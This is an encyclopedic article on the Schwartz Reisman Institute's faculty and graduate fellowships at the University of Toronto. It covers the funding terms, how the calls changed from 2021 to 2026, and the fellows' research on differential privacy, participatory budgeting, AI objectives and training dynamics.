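# Faculty and graduate fellowships at the Schwartz Reisman Institute, University of Toronto

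## The institute and how its fellowships work

The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI) is a research institute at the University of Toronto. Its members study how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies affect people, laws and institutions. They come from computer science, law, philosophy, medicine and many other fields. Since 2020, SRI has awarded fellowships to the university's professors and graduate students. Professors receive $25,000 over two years, and students receive $7,500 over one year. All amounts are in Canadian dollars.

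### The gift and the directors

SRI was established through a $100 million gift to the university in March 2019 from the foundation of Gerald (Gerry) Schwartz, founder of the private equity firm Onex, and Heather Reisman, founder of the bookseller Indigo. It was the largest donation in the university's history. The University of Toronto's *$100-million gift from Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman will power Canadian Innovation* (2019) is mostly about a building, a 750,000-square-foot complex in two towers for AI researchers, medical laboratories and startups. It gives less space to the institute, for which the promises include a director, a named chair, a research fund and "new fellowships". The announcement does not specify how the university would divide the money between construction and research. Times Higher Education's *Toronto gets record gift to study artificial intelligence* (2019)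 describes the gift as paying both to build the complex and to staff it.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and of strategic management, was the institute's first director. Canadian Healthcare Technology reported her appointment in August 2019 in *Schwartz Reisman Institute appoints inaugural director*. She stepped down in December 2023, and Kelly Lyons of the Faculty of Information became interim director on January 1, 2024, the institute announced. David Lie, a computer security researcher, began a four-year term as permanent director on July 1, 2024. According to the institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024), the chair Hadfield had held became two chairs the same day, held by Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud. Both are computer scientists who work on AI safety, the effort to make AI systems behave reliably and without unintended harm.

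### Five kinds of appointment

The Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) uses several similar titles. A faculty fellow is a University of Toronto professor with a two-year SRI grant for a particular project. A graduate fellow is a student at the university, usually working towards a PhD, whom SRI appoints for one year with a stipend. A faculty affiliate is a professor who belongs to SRI's research community without holding a fellowship. A research lead is a professor whom SRI appoints to run one of its own projects and help shape its research direction. SRI's *Eight research leads drive SRI's mission forward with new projects* covers the 2025–26 group. A postdoctoral fellow already has a doctorate and joins SRI through a separate appointment. SRI's *New cohort of SRI faculty affiliates and postdocs announced for 2025* lists three postdoctoral fellows and eight new faculty affiliates.

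Affiliates may apply for a faculty fellowship, and all four of the first faculty fellows stayed on as affiliates when their grants ended, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Inaugural SRI Faculty Fellows build bridges between disciplines*. So a professor's affiliation with SRI does not show that they received fellowship money. The SRI Embedded Ethics Graduate Teaching Fellowship is a separate award from the graduate fellowship. The University of Toronto's *Meet the Team* describes it as recognizing students in philosophy and neighbouring disciplines for teaching across departments.

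### The faculty fellowship

SRI appointed its first fellows, four professors and 15 students, in 2020. Its *Announcing the inaugural cohort of Schwartz Reisman faculty and graduate fellows* doesn't give funding amounts, which first appear in the 2021 calls. The latest rules for professors are in SRI's *Call for 2024–2026 Schwartz Reisman Faculty Fellows*, since the 2025 and 2026 calls were for graduate students only.

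The Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) offered up to four places in its 2024 call, each worth $25,000 over two years. Professors could apply at any career stage, which SRI considered when judging them. Applicants needed a research post or a continuing teaching post at the university, though professors on limited-term contracts also qualified. "Status-only" professors, who hold a university title but have their main employer elsewhere, did not qualify. According to the questions and answers in SRI's *2024 call for Schwartz Reisman faculty and graduate fellowships now open*, projects could include collaborators at other universities, but SRI would not give them money or a title. Former fellows could apply again, but first-time applicants had priority.

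Applicants submitted a research statement. About 1,500 words described the project, its likely scholarly and social or economic effects, a deliverable such as a publication or workshop, and a rough, non-binding budget. Another 500 words explained how the project fitted SRI's priorities, and 500 more covered how the applicant would work with people in other fields and which of them were likely to care about the results. Applicants also submitted a curriculum vitae and up to three writing samples, and could add a statement on diversity, equity and inclusion. They did not need a letter of reference.

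SRI judged these applications on five criteria: the project's potential impact, its fit with the institute's goals, diversity of perspective, the applicant's ability to engage with a multidisciplinary community, and a research record suited to the applicant's career stage. The call gives no weights for them.

Fellows could use the grant to pay students and other trainees, compensate research subjects, or buy themselves out of teaching. Computing, data collection, materials and some travel also qualified if the expense related directly to the project. In the first cohort, one fellow hired two community researchers, and another used the money partly to free up time to apply for a larger federal grant. The fellowship works best as seed money because, spread evenly, it comes to $12,500 a year, which might cover part of a research assistant's pay but is too little to run a laboratory.

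The spending period for the 2024 intake ran from July 1, 2024 to June 30, 2026. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Call for 2021-2023 Faculty Fellows* had offered the same $25,000 for a slightly shorter term, from September 1, 2021 to June 30, 2023. The *Call for 2022-2024 Faculty Fellows* lengthened the term to two years, and the *Call for 2023–2025 Faculty Fellows* moved the final report's deadline from the last day of the term to April 30, two months earlier.

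In return, faculty fellows take part in SRI's activities and lead some of them, including the weekly seminar. They keep in regular contact with the other fellows, research leads and affiliates. They submit the final report and, with help from SRI's communications staff, produce at least one piece about the research for the public, such as a blog post, op-ed or interview.

Applicants must propose a deliverable, but these duties do not mention it. A fellow could meet the listed terms by writing a blog post, attending the seminars and filing a report, without publishing a paper. Those terms seem reasonable for $25,000, but they mean that one has to look for papers to judge whether the research succeeded, because the fellowship's own paperwork cannot show it.

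### The graduate fellowship

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Call for 2024–2025 Schwartz Reisman Graduate Fellows* offered up to 15 students $7,500 each. Applicants had to be in a full-time graduate program at the University of Toronto. SRI expected to choose mainly PhD students but would take exceptional master's students. It also welcomed people with only an emerging interest in technology and society. International students and students living outside Toronto could apply, but postdoctoral researchers could not. Newcomers had priority, as they did among the professors.

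Students wrote about 750 words on their research, 500 on its fit with SRI's goals and 500 on working across disciplines, including why this was a good time in their degree to join. The diversity statement was again optional. They also sent a curriculum vitae, an official or unofficial transcript and up to three writing samples, and a referee sent SRI a letter of at most 300 words. SRI assessed applications on the quality of the proposal, the student's potential as a scholar, fit with SRI's goals, ability to engage with other disciplines, and diversity of perspective.

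When asked whether a student could apply in the same year as a supervisor, the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) said that it assessed each application individually while trying to balance cohesiveness, potential for collaboration and diversity across the cohort. A proposal's chances therefore depend partly on how well it fits with the others, and a rejection does not necessarily mean that SRI thought the work was weak.

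None of the criteria mentions AI safety or AI governance, but a project on either can qualify under the requirement that it fit SRI's goals, which are broad. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *2021 call for SRI faculty and graduate fellowships now open* listed data privacy, computer security, the regulation of emerging technologies and value alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values) among the research topics of the institute's leaders, and it did not restrict applicants to set themes. The emphasis may have narrowed since then. The summary of the 2025–2028 strategic plan in the institute's *What's Happening* lists safe AI systems first among three central concerns, ahead of data integrity and the social impacts of technology.

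SRI normally pays the $7,500, about $144 a week over a full year, as a stipend, on condition that it supports the student's research. It can reimburse expenses where a stipend is not feasible. Graduate fellows meet as a cohort every week and also attend the weekly seminar. Together they plan and run a spring workshop, and each produces one public-facing piece and a final report.

### What changed between 2021 and 2026

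The dates changed between the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Call for 2021-2022 Graduate Fellows* and the University of Toronto's *Call for 2026 Schwartz Reisman Fellowships*, but the stipend was $7,500 in both, so inflation has reduced its value.

| Graduate call | Applications due | Term | Final report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | June 25, 2021 | September 1, 2021 to August 31, 2022 | August 31, 2022 |
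| 2022 | February 6, 2022 | July 1, 2022 to June 30, 2023 | June 30, 2023 |
| 2023 | February 5, 2023 | July 1, 2023 to June 30, 2024 | April 30, 2024 |
| 2024 | February 4, 2024 | July 1, 2024 to June 30, 2025 | April 30, 2025 |
| 2025 | February 9, 2025 | One year | No date in the university's notice |
| 2026 | February 8, 2026 | One year | No date in the university's notice |

The Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) moved the application deadline from June to February and the start of the term from September to July in its *Call for 2022-2023 Graduate Fellows*. Two cohorts therefore overlapped in July and August 2022. SRI also began asking for a transcript that year.

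The Schwartz Reisman Institute's next call is for 2023–24, although its heading still reads *Call for 2022–2023 Graduate Fellows*. SRI moved the final report up to April 30, so fellows now report two months before their year ends. It also dropped a question about building "engaged communities" and cut the written answers from about 2,050 words to 1,750. Applicants had needed the ability to "collaborate in a multidisciplinary team", but from 2023 they only had to be able to engage with a multidisciplinary research community. The new wording seems closer to what fellows do, since most bring their own project.

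In 2024 SRI added the optional diversity statement and tightened the duties slightly. The new terms dropped the words "whenever possible" from the requirement to attend seminars, and required the public-facing piece to relate to the fellow's proposed research. The 2024 call also doesn't mention the "Cohort Leads" who were to guide the workshop under earlier calls.

The 2025 call kept the limit of 15 places, according to the University of Toronto's *Call for 2025 Schwartz Reisman Fellowships*. A repost by Ogar (2024), *Schwartz Reisman Institute Graduate Fellowships 2025 (up to $7,500)*, lists the same documents as the year before and nearly the same criteria. Unlike the four earlier calls, the University of Toronto's *Call for 2025 Schwartz Reisman Institute Graduate Fellowships* mentions "an opportunity to renew as an affiliate", and the 2026 notice repeats the offer. Neither notice offers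 any money with the renewal, so it probably extends a student's membership but not the stipend.

### What the money amounts to

A full intake commits SRI to $212,500 in awards, excluding staff and events: $100,000 for four professors at $25,000 each and $112,500 for 15 students at $7,500 each. If SRI filled every place every year, it would also spend $212,500 on awards each year, because eight professors would be drawing $12,500 each at any one time. This amount is about a fifth of one percent of the founding gift.

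The SRI stipend has become smaller relative to ordinary PhD funding, which has just risen sharply. *U of T to increase base funding for PhD students to $40,000* (Kalvapalle, 2024) reports that from fall 2025 the university guaranteed $40,000 a year, including tuition, to PhD students in the first four or five years of their programs. In the Faculty of Arts & Science, the minimum for 2025–26 is $31,551 after tuition and fees, according to the University of Toronto's *How Graduate Funding Works in A&S*. The SRI stipend equals just under a quarter of that, compared with about a third a year earlier, when the minimum was $21,750. The funding package can include at most $7,200 of income from work as a teaching assistant, slightly less than the fellowship is worth.

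The fellowship pays students $7,500 a year, which supplements their income but isn't enough to live on in Toronto. It matters most to students past their guaranteed years of funding.

The stipend may not always add to that income. At the University of Toronto's faculty of social work, the $40,000 package includes fellowships and other academic awards as well as pay for research and teaching. If a department counted the SRI stipend towards the guarantee, it would save $7,500 and the student would be no better off. SRI's calls from 2021 to 2024 do not specify whether departments can do this. The Varsity's *Graduate students discuss U of T's increased base funding implementation* (2025) reports on an open letter in which a coalition of graduate students urged the university not to pay for the higher base by clawing back other funding.

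## The first two cohorts, appointed in 2020 and 2021

SRI appointed four professors and 15 graduate students in 2020, and the same numbers in 2021. The 30 graduate places went to 28 people, because two computer science students, Lillio Mok and Reid McIlroy-Young, held the fellowship in both years.

Computer scientists were the largest group in the first cohort, making up two of the four professors and six of the students. The other two professors worked in Indigenous science and technology studies and in the philosophy of science. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, three students came from law and one each from religion, biomedical engineering, criminology, psychology, anthropology and health policy. The second cohort was spread more evenly across fields. The institute's *New cohort of SRI graduate fellows expand research to digital labour* lists four students from engineering,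 three from computer science, two from psychology, two from health research, and one each from education, information studies, political science and the history and philosophy of science. That year's professors came from computer science, psychology, law and occupational therapy.

At the time, the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) organized its research around four themes, which it called "conversations". In 2021 it encouraged applicants to connect their proposals to at least one, though the call does not list them. An applicant's willingness to work with other fields probably mattered more, since SRI's *Strategic Plan 2021–2024* (2021) describes interdisciplinary engagement as "a centrepiece of our rubric" for choosing fellows.

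### Aleksandar Nikolov and differential privacy

Nikolov, a computer scientist, studies how to publish facts about a group of people without exposing any one of them. His fellowship project concerned two shortcomings of differential privacy, a mathematical standard for doing this. The standard fits badly with existing privacy laws, and it can give inaccurate results about small groups.

The usual alternative is to de-identify the data by removing names, addresses and other identifiers before anyone analyses them. *To guarantee privacy, focus on the algorithms, not the data*, published by Nicolas Papernot and Nikolov in January 2021, explains why this often fails. Papernot, a computer security researcher, was an SRI faculty affiliate. The main example is Myki, the transit card of the Australian state of Victoria. In 2018 the state government released a large file of trips for a data competition,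 with a random string in place of each card number. Three researchers first found their own cards by looking up trips they remembered taking, and two trips were usually enough. They could then find a coworker's card by checking which one had tapped on beside theirs on a couple of known occasions, and see the coworker's weekend outings and visits to the doctor. They also found a state politician's card from the politician's tweets about boarding trains.

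Publishing only totals doesn't guarantee privacy. Suppose someone asks how many computer science professors at the University of Toronto smoke, and then how many of those not born in Bulgaria smoke. Subtracting the second number from the first reveals whether the one professor born in Bulgaria smokes. Adding a little random error to the totals doesn't help much if an attacker can ask enough questions. In *Public consultation on the Privacy Act*, Nikolov and Papernot cite an attack on Diffix, a commercial system that already restricted questions and added noise to its answers. The attack took less than four seconds on a laptop. They also cite the US Census Bureau's finding that it could reconstruct the exact block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of 46% of the population from its published 2010 tables, or 71% if it allowed an error of one year in age.

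Differential privacy is a property of the method of analysis. Let M be an analysis that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. If ε is 0, the data have no influence on the result, so the result is perfectly private but useless. A larger ε allows more accuracy but gives less protection.

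Randomized response, an old survey technique, shows how this works. A survey asks people whether they smoke, and each person flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they tell the truth. If it lands tails, they flip again to choose yes or no at random. A smoker therefore answers yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a non-smoker with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and it is also 3 for the answer no, with the roles reversed. So e^ε = 3, and ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

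A yes is then weak evidence about the person who gave it. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a colleague smoked should raise that to about 43% on seeing the colleague's yes. The survey can still estimate the smoking rate of the group. If a fraction p of people smoke, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2, so a result of 35% gives an estimated smoking rate of 20%. The coins add a standard error of only about 0.9 percentage points to that estimate with 10,000 respondents, but about 9 points with 100. Nikolov set out to address this problem with small groups.

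The same survey shows why the standard conflicts with laws based on identifying people. The surveyors could publish every respondent's name next to the coin-flipped answer, and ε would still be ln 3. The names would reveal who took part, but each person's true answer would keep the same protection. The table would fail a legal test of whether data identify someone, because it names every respondent. The Myki file contained no names, yet it exposed people's movements.

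Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from learning things about a person that would be just as apparent without that person's data, such as a health risk that a study finds in everyone with a certain gene. It also doesn't normally protect the raw records. The Schwartz Reisman Institute describes the benefit as a guarantee if a data set is breached, which is wrong for most uses. A thief who copies a hospital's original files learns everything in them, even if the hospital's published statistics are differentially private. Papernot and Nikolov also called for access controls on the data. The breach guarantee does hold for randomized response, because the surveyor never receives the true answers.

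### Bill C-11 and its successors

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-11 in November 2020 to replace the privacy rules for businesses. The bill defined de-identifying personal information as using technical processes to modify it so that nobody could foreseeably use it, alone or with other information, to identify an individual. Papernot and Nikolov objected that nobody can tell whether a data set meets this definition by looking at it, because the answer depends on what a future attacker will know. It is possible, however, to prove properties of a method of analysis that hold against every attacker.

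Nikolov and Papernot then worked with two of SRI's research leads, the law professor Lisa Austin and David Lie, who later became its director. The four wrote a blog post on the mismatch between privacy law and data analysis, and expanded it into an article for the 2021 Privacy Law Scholars Conference. They also met a Member of Parliament, whom SRI does not name, and explained what they thought was wrong with C-11. Nikolov and Papernot separately sent their argument to a federal consultation on the Privacy Act, which covers government bodies. The justice department published the submission, which Nikolov signed as an SRI faculty fellow. This is evidence from outside SRI that the fellowship led to policy work.

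The meeting did not change C-11, which lapsed when Parliament dissolved for an election on August 15, 2021. The law firm Gowling WLG lists two further attempts. Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, lapsed in January 2025, and Bill C-36 followed in June 2026.

C-27 was weaker than C-11 on the point that concerned Nikolov. It defined de-identified information as information from which nobody could "directly" identify an individual, and accepted that some risk of identification would remain. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *We need a 21st century framework for 21st century problems*, Austin, Nikolov, Papernot and Lie pointed out that a data set could meet this test even if an attacker could easily identify people by combining it with other data. The bill prohibited re-identification only by organizations, not by rogue employees or members of the public who obtained leaked data. It also required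 safeguards proportionate to the purpose of the de-identification and the sensitivity of the data. The four authors doubted that this would help, since a company might satisfy the requirement just by preventing direct identification.

They also complained that the bill gave companies the wrong incentive. It let companies use personal information for internal research without consent if they de-identified it first, and de-identifying meant modifying the data. A company would qualify if it removed names from its records, but might not if it left them intact and ran a differentially private analysis, which would protect its customers better.

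The four proposed replacing "de-identified" with "functionally non-identifying". Information would qualify if its handling did not make identifying someone reasonably foreseeable or significantly more likely, and an organization could achieve this by modifying the data, using a privacy-protective analysis or controlling access. They also proposed defining privacy risk to include the risk of learning something about a person "that could not be learned without their data". This expresses roughly the same comparison as the inequality above in words a court could use. Neither this definition nor "significantly more likely" specifies how large ε may be, so a regulator would have to choose a number, or at least approve one for each kind of use.

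Papernot made the case to a parliamentary committee studying C-27 and credited discussions with the other three, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. This seems to have had little effect on the wording of the new bill, C-36. Its definition of de-identifying differs from C-27's by one word, "although" for "though", judging by the text in privacylawyer.ca's *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026). C-36 does keep de-identified information under the law's protection and exempts only anonymized information, which organizations must have altered irreversibly. The bill was at second reading in the summer of 2026 and had not yet been debated, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026).

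Under its strategic plan, SRI measures its regulatory work by the number of SRI-inspired mechanisms that governments, companies or civil society groups adopt or pilot. Nothing in the text of C-36 would count as one of these mechanisms, though Parliament could still amend it.

### Nisarg Shah and participatory budgeting

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Shah, also a computer scientist, studied what to ask voters on the ballot, how to turn their votes into a list of funded projects, and how to make the outcome fair.

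The choice of ballot matters because most ballots don't record how much people care. Suppose a town of 100 voters can afford either a playground or a clinic, and each voter has one unit of benefit to divide between them. For 51 voters the playground is worth 0.51 and the clinic 0.49. For the other 49 the clinic is worth 1 and the playground nothing. If voters rank the two, the playground wins 51 to 49 and produces a total benefit of about 26, although the clinic would have produced about 74. A voting method's distortion is the highest possible ratio of the best available total to the total it produces, over all the preferences that voters might have.

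*Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, whose authors include Benadè, Procaccia and Shah, compares four ballots by their distortion. Voters could rank projects by value, rank them by value for money, choose their favourite set of projects within the budget, or approve every project worth more to them than a stated threshold. Threshold approval did best. With m projects, its distortion grows no faster than (log m)², while the paper's best method for rankings has a bound of √m × log m, which is much larger when there are many projects. In the example above, a threshold of 0.4 gives the clinic 100 approvals and the playground 51. A threshold of 0.5 would again select the playground, so the result depends heavily on the threshold the organizers set.

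That result can't be credited to the fellowship, because Benade, Nath and colleagues published it at a conference in 2017, when Shah was at Harvard. It also assumes that the projects' total benefit is the same for every voter, which is doubtful if, say, most of the projects would help poorer residents. Without some such assumption, none of the standard ballots can guarantee a good outcome. *The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting* (Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues, 2025), on which Shah was again an author, instead assumes that voters give some weight to the common good. If voters judge whole bundles of projects, the distortion becomes logarithmic with a polynomial number of bundles and constant with a still larger number, though real voters would presumably tire well before judging that many.

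The Schwartz Reisman Institute credits Shah's fellowship with 13 papers and four preprints on voting and algorithmic fairness, one of them written with Nikolov. He also used the money to run user studies of the proposed methods and pay for help from a postdoctoral researcher. He gave 16 talks, including ones to the Canada Revenue Agency and the Toronto Public Library. Thirteen papers is a lot for $25,000, so other grants and salaries must have paid for much of that work.

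### The other faculty fellows

Anna Su, a law professor, asked whether human rights could be used to govern AI and other digital technologies. Constitutions mainly limit what states may do, but technology companies now set many of the rules for public speech through their terms and conditions. Digital constitutionalism is the idea of placing constitutional limits on that private power, for example through a charter of digital rights. Someone would have to enforce such a charter against companies that operate in many countries, and Su said existing theory falls short partly because the digital world crosses national borders. The institute's *SRI faculty fellows advance interdisciplinary research on the social impacts of AI* lists a new course, New Technologies and International Law, and two public appearances, but no publication. Su's is the only clear AI governance project among the eight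 faculty fellowships, and she later became an SRI research lead.

Jason Plaks, a psychologist, studied which features of a machine lead people to accept or reject its decisions in morally difficult settings such as hospital triage. He designed four projects around the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which participants believe they are dealing with an AI agent while a hidden person controls its replies. This lets researchers vary one feature, such as the agent's apparent emotions, values or autonomy, without building a machine that has it. The drawback is that actual AI systems may behave differently from a person following a script. He published his findings on trust in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*. The Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) reports only that distinct psychological features can raise or lower trust, without identifying which features did so or by how much. Plaks had six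 more manuscripts in preparation when his term ended in 2023. SRI connects the research to AI alignment, but the projects examine when people trust machines, which they may do even when a machine is untrustworthy.

Kristen Bos worked with community researchers to make industry-reported pollution data more useful to people living near the plants, and negotiated a release from the usual Crown copyright over the research. Karina Vold, a philosopher who is now an SRI research lead, studied how people can learn from AI systems and retain what they learn when they no longer have the system. Rosalie Wang brought together older adults, carers, clinicians and entrepreneurs to work out how AI-enabled assistive technology should fit into networks of care. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Four new SRI faculty fellows expand research to robotics, decolonialism*, Ishtiaque Ahmed proposed to build on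 his work in rural and religious communities in Bangladesh. He went on to publish six papers towards an ethics of AI that draws on moral traditions from the Global South.

### The graduate fellows

Going by SRI's published descriptions, four of the 30 graduate places went to AI safety projects (those of Noam Kolt, Elliot Creager, Maayan Shvo and Davide Gentile) and two to AI governance projects (those of Morgan MacInnes and Mohammad Yaghini). A looser count could reach 11 by adding McIlroy-Young's work on chess, Shabnam Haghzare's on automated vehicles for older drivers, Daniel Wilson's on the gap between what people intend and what they do, Matthew Marinett's on accountability for content moderation and Daniel Konikoff's on police technology. The two repeat appointments hardly affect either count, because neither of Mok's projects is included and McIlroy-Young's second was about advertising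 on YouTube.

These counts cover only planned work. SRI later published articles about the results of both groups of professors, but it announced the graduate fellows at the start of their terms, and those announcements don't link any paper to the award.

Kolt, a doctoral student in law, proposed to audit language models on legal tasks. Such models might help people who can't afford a lawyer, but only if their answers are reliable. In 2020, researchers had not studied their reliability closely enough to show that anyone could use them safely and fairly. The release of ChatGPT drew public attention to the question two years later. In a recruitment notice, where one would expect favourable quotations, the Schwartz Reisman Institute quotes Kolt as saying that joining SRI provided "the connections and confidence to begin an ambitious project".

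Creager's computer science project started from the fact that people often disagree about what behaviour is acceptable, and that the "correct" rule for a machine can be just as ambiguous. A machine learning system learns from examples, and several rules may fit the same examples but give different answers in new cases. Creager planned to compare how people and machine learning researchers resolve such ambiguities, and to use the comparison to find new ways to align AI systems with human values.

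Shvo, also in computer science, approached alignment through empathy, asking whether a system that could model people's feelings would be better at doing what they want. That ability alone would not be enough, because it can also be used to manipulate people. Gentile, an engineering student in the second cohort, worked on explanations that would let people without AI expertise understand and manage AI systems where failure could be disastrous, such as in the control room of a nuclear power plant.

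McIlroy-Young used chess to study how human decisions differ from a machine's. Chess suits this because programs play far better than people, often in ways people find hard to follow. The project was to extract general features of the game from trained models and use them to make AI systems behave more like people. This would matter for safety if people can more easily predict and work with a machine that plays as they do, though such a machine would also copy human mistakes. SRI's description doesn't present safety as the aim.

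Like Shah, Evi Micha studied how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The project covered voting and newer uses, such as machine learning systems that select which advertisements to show. Micha credited SRI's reading and discussion groups with providing an introduction to related fields of research.

MacInnes, a political scientist, planned to study how military uses of AI could lead to a new kind of arms race and which governance mechanisms might limit the damage. Yaghini, in electrical and computer engineering, worked on the governance of machine learning models, including how to establish who owns a model and how an outsider could audit one without intruding on it.

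## The cohorts appointed from 2022 to 2024

For 2022, SRI again offered up to four faculty and 15 graduate fellowships (*2022 call for SRI faculty and graduate fellowships now open*). It appointed four professors and 16 graduate students in 2023, and four professors and 15 graduate students in 2024.

The Faculty of Information had the most graduate fellows in 2023, with four, followed by computer science with three. The other nine each came from a different department, including forestry, philosophy and medical biophysics. In 2024 computer science had six of the 15 places, information had two, and seven other fields had one each. Of the eight professors appointed in those two years, two were psychologists, and chemical engineering, information, English, pharmacy, management and political science had one each.

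### The 2022 cohort

The 2022 cohort is the least well documented of the three. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Graduate Workshop* identifies three of the cohort's students. Reem Ayad, in psychology, asked whether feeling close to a virtual assistant changes how people judge it morally. Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat, in computer science, studied how computing technologies leave out religious and traditional ethics, and how to design systems in which different values can coexist. Yuxing Zhang, of the Faculty of Information, worked on media, data and the ethics of AI.

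David Lie's computer security group at the University of Toronto announced that Wenjun Qiu had received an award for work combining privacy law, machine learning and security. The University of Toronto's *2022 Spring DSR Newsletter* (2022) reports an award to Anne-Marie Fowler, a doctoral student in religion who was developing an account of AI ethics from philosophies of science, time and infinity. Sharon Ferguson used language-analysis software to study engineering design and companies' digital communications.

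Vinyas Harish was training as both a doctor and a public health researcher. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's 2024 call lists Harish as a 2022–23 fellow, but its earlier announcement lists Harish in the 2021–22 cohort. Either Harish held the fellowship twice or one of the dates is wrong. Harish studied how health institutions and private companies should govern their partnerships when they use new technologies in a public health emergency. The project led to at least one publication, an article in *PLOS Digital Health* that stresses the need for robust governance frameworks, according to the institute's *SRI's annual conference, Absolutely Interdisciplinary, returns in May of 2024*.

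The cohort's workshop in June 2023 was about the limits of AI. One of its two public discussions was on whether it might be necessary to limit the rapid advance of AI until people better understood how to manage the risks. None of the individual projects above addressed that question directly.

### Silviu Pitis and the choice of an objective

The Schwartz Reisman Institute announced the 2023 fellows before their terms began, so its project descriptions cover planned work. Two of those projects, both by doctoral students in computer science, were clearly about AI safety.

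Silviu Pitis studied what objective a general-purpose AI agent should pursue and how its designers should represent it. Much of this work concerned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The obvious reward for a chess program is winning, but an assistant that works for many people on many tasks has no obvious reward, and its designers have to combine what different people want.

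The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that narrows the choice. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and that the agent's do too. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. Then the value the agent places on an option must be a weighted sum of the values that the people place on it:

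V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ (plus a constant, which makes no difference to any choice).

The theorem does not specify the weights, so someone still has to decide how much each person counts.

A further difficulty is that an agent serving people who differ in patience can abandon its plans without learning anything new. Economists have known about this problem for decades. A reinforcement learning agent usually values a reward r that arrives after t steps at γᵗr, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose Ann's discount factor is 0.9 a year, Ben's is 0.5, and the agent gives them equal weight. In two years it will be able to do either a favour worth 1 to Ann or one worth 2 to Ben. Today, Ann's favour is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 and Ben's is worth 0.5² × 2 = 0.5, so the agent plans to help Ann. After two years, the favours are worth 1 and 2, so the agent, still weighing the two people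 equally, helps Ben instead.

The agent can avoid this by carrying the old discounts forward, so that in the second year Ann's weight is 0.81 and Ben's is 0.25. But then the reward for doing the same favour in the same situation depends on how much time has passed, whereas standard reinforcement learning assumes that it depends only on the current situation and the action. Ben also loses nearly all influence, since after ten years Ann's weight is about 357 times his. Designers could instead assign everyone the same discount factor, but that would misrepresent what at least one of them wants. So even if designers knew exactly whom an agent should serve and what those people want, they would still have to decide how to combine their preferences.

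### Michael Zhang and safety through training

Michael Zhang, who specialized in neural network optimization, planned to use "training dynamics" to build safety features into models. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, in small steps to reduce its errors. Training dynamics are the way the weights change during this process. Many sets of weights can fit the training examples, and the dynamics determine which set the network ends up with.

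A model with two weights, a and b, can show this. It scores a reply by adding a if the reply is honest and b if it is pleasing. In the training examples, every good reply is both honest and pleasing and should score 1, and every bad reply is neither and should score 0. Any a and b that add up to 1 fit these examples perfectly. Since the two features always occur together, ordinary training changes a and b by the same amount at each step. If both start at 0, they end at 0.5 each. If a starts at 0.8 and b at 0, they end at 0.9 and 0.1. Both trained models fit the examples perfectly, but the first scores a pleasing lie at 0.5 and the second scores it at 0.1.

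In a large network, the step size and the order of the examples can also affect the result. Working on training is attractive because safe behaviour would be part of the model, whereas a user might get around a filter added afterwards. One difficulty is that the developers need some way to recognize the safer path, which is easy with two labelled weights but very hard with billions of unlabelled ones. Another is that someone who trains the model further can move the weights again. SRI's short description of the project does not identify the safety features Zhang had in mind.

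Balagopal Unnikrishnan, a computer science student in the 2024 cohort, worked on a medical version of the same problem. A model trained on X-rays may learn to recognize a hospital's scanner instead of the disease if most of the sick patients in its training data came from that hospital. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Unnikrishnan planned to develop algorithms to reduce such biases in models that read radiology and ultrasound images.

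Micaela Elisa Consens, another 2024 fellow in computer science, wanted to see which parts of the input affect the output of models that analyse genomes. These models are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One planned method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the model's output and divides it among the units in the previous layer according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until each piece of the input DNA sequence has a share. The aim was to understand biology, but safety researchers use similar methods to look for unwanted reasoning in language models.

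### Simulated societies and social reasoning

William Cunningham, a psychologist appointed in 2023, builds computer models of social behaviour by combining reinforcement learning with neuroscience and behavioural science. Rebekah Gelpí, a doctoral student in his department and a fellow in 2024, used similar methods to study how conventions, inequality and stereotypes arise in groups.

In this kind of research, many artificial agents share an environment, and each learns from its own rewards. For example, agents might meet in pairs in a corridor and get a reward if both keep to their right or both keep to their left. If 60% of the agents currently keep right, then keeping right succeeds 60% of the time and keeping left 40%. The agents gradually learn to keep right, which increases the reward for doing so, until nearly all of them do it. If only 40% had kept right at the start, the group would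 have settled on the left. No agent chose the convention, and a researcher can rerun the whole history with one condition changed, which is impossible with a real society. But people have reasons, memories and institutions that the agents lack, so a simulation can show that a mechanism can produce a pattern, but not that it produced the pattern among people.

Gelpí's fellowship project was a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for social reasoning in language models. According to the institute, it was meant to show how models represent social situations internally and where their reasoning resembles or differs from people's.

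A classic experiment with children illustrates what such a benchmark might test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. Most children under four say the box, because that is where the marble is. Older children say the basket, because they understand that Sally falsely believes the marble is still there.

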